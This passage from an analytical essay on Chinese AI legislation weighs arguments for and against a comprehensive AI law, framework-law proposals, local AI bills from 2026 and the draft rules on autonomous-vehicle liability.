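Ministries had also begun work on AI ethics before the legislature wrote that the state "improves AI ethical norms". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces this work to a 2022 policy document and to general measures on science ethics from 2023.

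Article 20 makes it easier for a ministry to argue that the legislature has recognized supervising AI as a task. Zhang's claim holds to that extent. But the article would not be a sufficient basis for a new licence, because it doesn't mention a licence or name an agency to grant one.

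## Is a single AI law premature?

Few people in the Chinese debate reject a comprehensive AI law outright. Most expect one eventually but disagree about whether legislators know enough to write it yet. There is a good case for delaying detailed rules on the technology, but a weaker one for delaying rules on liability and training data, where disputes have already begun and neither ministries nor cities have the power to settle them. The legislature could still address those disputes by amending the Civil Code or the Copyright Law, without passing a single AI law.

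### Reasons to wait

Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua University's law school, accepted that AI needs regulation but saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou was speaking at a forum in Beijing in the spring of 2025, a few weeks before the State Council published the plan that left out the bill's name. Zhou was also reluctant to draw on the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI uses by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses it allows.

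The doubt about the EU model concerns one design for an AI law, so it has little bearing on when to pass one. Besides, Shenzhen and Shanghai already grade AI by risk. Their 2022 AI regulations require advance assessment of high-risk uses and rely on disclosure and later checks for the rest. Several cities and provinces are following that pattern in their 2026 bills.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a fuller argument in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi thinks legislators first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules and regulators are working. Unless they understand the industries, in Zhi's view, they cannot decide what the law should cover or how strict it should be. Zhi also fears that a law covering every use of AI would become a set of empty principles. The vague wording of Article 20 of the Cybersecurity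 Law suggests that this fear is reasonable, although Zhi considers the article a solid legal basis.

Legislators cannot easily tell when they have met Zhi's first condition. Zhang Li, a vice-dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told the business news outlet Yicai that it is hard to say when a technology counts as mature. Zhang was defending restraint in the rules for self-driving cars, but if nobody can identify maturity, waiting for it can justify any delay. Experts interviewed for Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) described the problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early, when its risks are hard to foresee, and difficult to control once they are clear.

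In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) defends the step-by-step approach by its results, arguing that each set of Chinese rules followed a problem people could already observe, from recommendation algorithms manipulating public opinion to emotional dependence on chatbots. Each set also built on earlier ones. For instance, the duty to label synthetic content first appeared in the 2022 deep synthesis provisions, and regulators expanded it into separate measures with national standards in 2025. Zhang concludes that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on the capacity to respond to new risks.

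Zhang also led one of the early scholars' drafts of a complete AI law. The two positions are compatible, because Zhang describes the current approach as a transition toward "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", without giving a date. Zhang notes in the same essay that generative models can cause harm unpredictably in many contexts. This is a difficulty for narrow rules, since a regulator who waits for a specific problem may write the next rule after the damage is done.

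Officials and scholars gave these reasons themselves. Outside analysts have added other motives, such as industry pressure and rivalry with the United States, which MLex mentioned in March 2025. MLex inferred these motives, but Wang Hongyu's 2024 warning about China's competitive position supports the inference.

The response to another proposal suggests how ministries may think about timing. In 2025, delegates to the National People's Congress proposed a law to promote the low-altitude economy. According to Changhao, the regulators agreed in principle but replied that the industry was still in transition and that other countries had no mature experience to draw on. They preferred to meet urgent needs with lower-level rules. Changhao reports no such explanation for the AI law, so the comparison is only an analogy.

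### Reasons to legislate now

Some delegates have repeatedly asked for an AI law. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* notes that Legal Daily ran a front-page report on 17 June 2025 about several delegates who wanted one. Digital Policy Alert gave the same date for the motion it recorded, so it probably used the date of the newspaper report, not the date of the delegates' proposals.

Some supporters of a comprehensive AI law are willing to wait for it. At the 2026 session, Li Shiliang, a delegate who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, called for steady progress on AI legislation. Li told Procuratorate Daily that a comprehensive law is necessary "in the long run".

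Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, is more insistent and has submitted proposals on AI for three consecutive years. Zhang argued to Cao (2026), in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, that the present rules are scattered, lack coordinated oversight and leave gaps in liability. Courts have ruled on cloned voices and on copyright infringement through generative AI, but Zhang doubts those rulings can serve as general rules. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told the same reporter that trying to write perfect rules early is unrealistic and "potentially stifling". Yan sees court rulings as a foundation for later legislation. But an ordinary Chinese judgment does not bind other courts as a common-law precedent would, which supports Zhang's doubt.

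The low rank of the existing rules causes a practical problem with training data. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to respect intellectual property, but copyright law determines whether training on a protected work is infringement, and it has no specific provision on this. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that a court can use the measures to judge how careful a provider should have been, but not as a direct basis for finding infringement. Some books now carry a notice forbidding their use in AI training.

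Zhi wants to wait but agrees with much of this. Zhi told Legal Daily that the rules on data, algorithms and computing power, including the lawful use of training data, have the most serious gaps and hold the industry back the most. Zhi would also like the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to be raised to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years.

None of this requires a single AI law. Zeng proposes a revised Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases. Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, recommends a similar approach to AI in general, in which legislators keep amending the existing branches of law as problems appear. That could work for copyright, where there is already a statute to amend. Wider data rights are harder, because officials do not agree that there is a gap. Changhao reports that when delegates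 proposed a Data Resource Law in 2025, the National Data Administration replied that existing policies already dealt with data property rights.

Liability is a similar case. In August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's image model would depict soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes if users asked. Pan Jingui, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that such a company cannot rely on the "safe harbor" that protects platforms hosting other people's material, because it chose the training data, designed the model and decided how to filter the results. This argument is persuasive when one company does all three, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility when one company makes the model, another builds a service on it and a user misuses the service. Scholars' early drafts of an AI law proposed answers, but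 for now courts have to rely mainly on general civil liability rules.

Companies complain more about duplicate rules than about gaps in the rules. In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released another scholars' draft, called version 1.0. Scholars interviewed by Caixin thought it offered solutions to three complaints: repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and a heavy burden on small and medium-sized companies. The drafters also wanted to protect users and creators by settling whether a company may train on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a chatbot's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence.

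The companion chatbot from the Cybersecurity Law example shows how the procedures accumulate. Its provider may have to file the algorithm and pass a security assessment under the 2023 measures, then carry out more safety assessments under the 2026 measures. The Cyberspace Administration led the work on both and could probably align these assessments without a new law. The ethics review measures came from ten departments, so combining that review with the others would need wider agreement or higher-ranking rules. A comprehensive law would reduce the burden only if it replaced some of these procedures; otherwise it would give companies another set of duties.

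### A law that sets only the framework

Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University Law School, took a middle position in the same Legal Daily interview as Zhi. Dai wants legislation to concentrate on a framework that identifies the social values and rights everyone in the AI industry must take into account, and determines who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Regulators could then change the technical details without going back to the legislature.

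This design answers part of Zhi's argument, because legislators can decide which agency is in charge of AI without predicting how the technology will develop. But Zhi's warning about empty principles applies to the part on values. The part on powers may be the hardest to agree on, though it looks modest, because scholars' early drafts differed on whether to create a new national AI office. A framework law that left this undecided would add little to Article 20.

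Liu Yanhong, a professor of criminal law at China University of Political Science and Law, also rejects both extremes. Liu told Procuratorate Daily that a unified law does not suit a field developing this fast, and that scattered rules cannot control its risks systematically. Liu instead proposes a "coordinated" model with graded supervision, but leaves open whether there should be a central statute.

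Official statements in 2026 are compatible with a framework law but do not commit anyone to it. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that in April Wang Hongyu signaled both new priorities and continuity with earlier thinking. In 2024 Wang wanted a general AI law to cover only issues common to the whole field, so continuity would suggest a short statute.

At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, the state planning agency, promised to sum up China's experience of governing AI and to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法). Caixin reported that separate legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The State Council's plan in May had used "comprehensive" but not "basic". The added word is consistent with a framework law, but it is weak evidence that the government is planning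 one.

### Local AI bills as a source of experience

Zhi expects local legislation to provide experience for a national law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, before large language models reached the public. A second wave followed in 2026, with bills in Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Guangzhou as well as the four below. The Xinhua weekly Liaowang surveyed this wave in *AI立法地方探路* (2026).

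| Place | Stage in mid-October 2026 | Notable provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | At first review | Providers must explain algorithmic decisions on request in fields such as health care, finance and justice |
| Nanjing | At first review | Limited trials of technologies whose risks are uncertain; monitoring of AI's effects on jobs |
| Guangdong | Public consultation held; first review expected soon | Support for an economy based on tokens, the units in which AI services measure and charge for use |
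| Hangzhou | Public consultation held; first review expected soon | A chapter on open-source AI; measures against employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissals |

The local bills are mainly meant to promote the industry. They also bring together in one local text many of the ministries' existing requirements, such as algorithm filing and content labels. Wen Yuheng, a colleague of Zhang Linghan's, told Liaowang that the similarity of the bills shows a consensus among local legislators. But the legislators drew on the same departmental rules and two regulations from 2022, so similar wording is weak evidence that the rules work.

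Shenzhen has produced better evidence. Its regulation requires the city government to publish lists of tasks for which AI could be useful. When the city's legislature reviewed this work, it found some tendency to publish the lists without carrying out enough of the projects, and the city addressed the problem in later policies. National drafters can learn from that result, but the 2026 bills can't provide similar evidence until they have passed and been in force for some time.

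Jiangsu's proposed duty to explain decisions could become a useful experiment. If the bill passes, officials can see how many people ask for explanations, how much the explanations cost to provide and whether anyone understands them. But the right would depend on a provincial regulation, so someone refused a loan in another province could not rely on it.

The drafters of Hangzhou's bill want to widen the fair use of copyrighted training data "moderately", with flexible supervision, according to the local newspaper Meiri Shangbao (2026). But they face a firmer limit, because a city cannot amend the Copyright Law, and the Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national statutes. Even if Hangzhou's regulators chose to be lenient toward a developer, an illustrator whose work it had used could still sue.

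The experts and local officials Liaowang interviewed recognize these limits. They want national law to establish that AI has no legal personality and that people bear responsibility, and to divide that responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use a system. They also want national rules on intellectual property in training data and model output.

### Self-driving cars as a test

The legislature has already tried to settle who is responsible for one kind of AI, autonomous vehicles. On 25 August 2026, He Rong, the minister of justice, presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on them. The public could comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The revision was still a draft in mid-November.

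Local governments had regulated first here too, starting with Shenzhen in 2022, and their definitions had diverged. Chongqing's regulation, in force since 1 November 2026, covers "intelligent connected vehicles", including cars that only assist the driver. Tianjin's uses the same term but lists only cars that can drive themselves at least under certain conditions, as Legal Daily's *多地加速推进自动驾驶专项立法* (2026) shows. The national draft would set a single definition for the whole country, under which a car is autonomous if it takes over the entire task of driving within the conditions it was designed for, and a car with only driver assistance counts as an ordinary car.

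The draft would require an autonomous car to pass a test on traffic rules and be registered before using public roads, according to Beijing News (2026). If the car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation, and a company that believed the system was not involved would have to prove it. The draft would also bar companies from exaggerating what their systems can do and make accident insurance compulsory for autonomous cars, though it leaves the insurance details to the State Council.

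If a self-driving system runs a red light and hands control back to the driver a second before a crash, the manufacturer is responsible for the red light because the system was on at the time. Responsibility for the crash is harder to assign, because the rules for ordinary cars apply after the handover, even though the danger arose while the car was driving itself. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, pointed out in Yicai's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026) that the draft has no clear rules for such handovers. It mainly covers how the authorities handle traffic violations. Compensation for victims, product liability and criminal liability would need further rules.

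Evidence is another difficulty. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology told National Business Daily (2026) that naming the responsible party is only a first step, because someone must still prove what state the car was in. Ji wants tamper-proof records of when the system was active and when the driver took over. Under the draft, the police could obtain a car's data after an accident. China News Service (2026) reported that Wang Tiemin, a member of the Standing Committee, asked for responsibility to vary with the level of automation.

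Zhang Li told Yicai that the time may not be ripe to settle civil liability in this law, because legislators would have to add manufacturers, operators and system developers to the people traditionally responsible. A general AI law would face the same problem with chatbots. The chapter is good evidence that sector legislation can settle a specific question, such as who is responsible for running a red light, but legislating for a single sector has so far only postponed the question of compensation.

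Some delegates want more than a chapter. Feng Xingya, the chairman of the carmaker GAC, wants the law to recognize the machine as the driver and to make the manufacturer fully responsible for the car's reliability when it drives itself. Fu Zitang, a delegate and law professor, told Legal Daily that local rules have limited force and reach, while the central rules are mostly low-ranking ministry documents. Fu therefore proposes a separate national law on autonomous vehicles. It would have to be consistent with the revised Road Traffic Safety Law and coordinated with the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, insurance and surveying.
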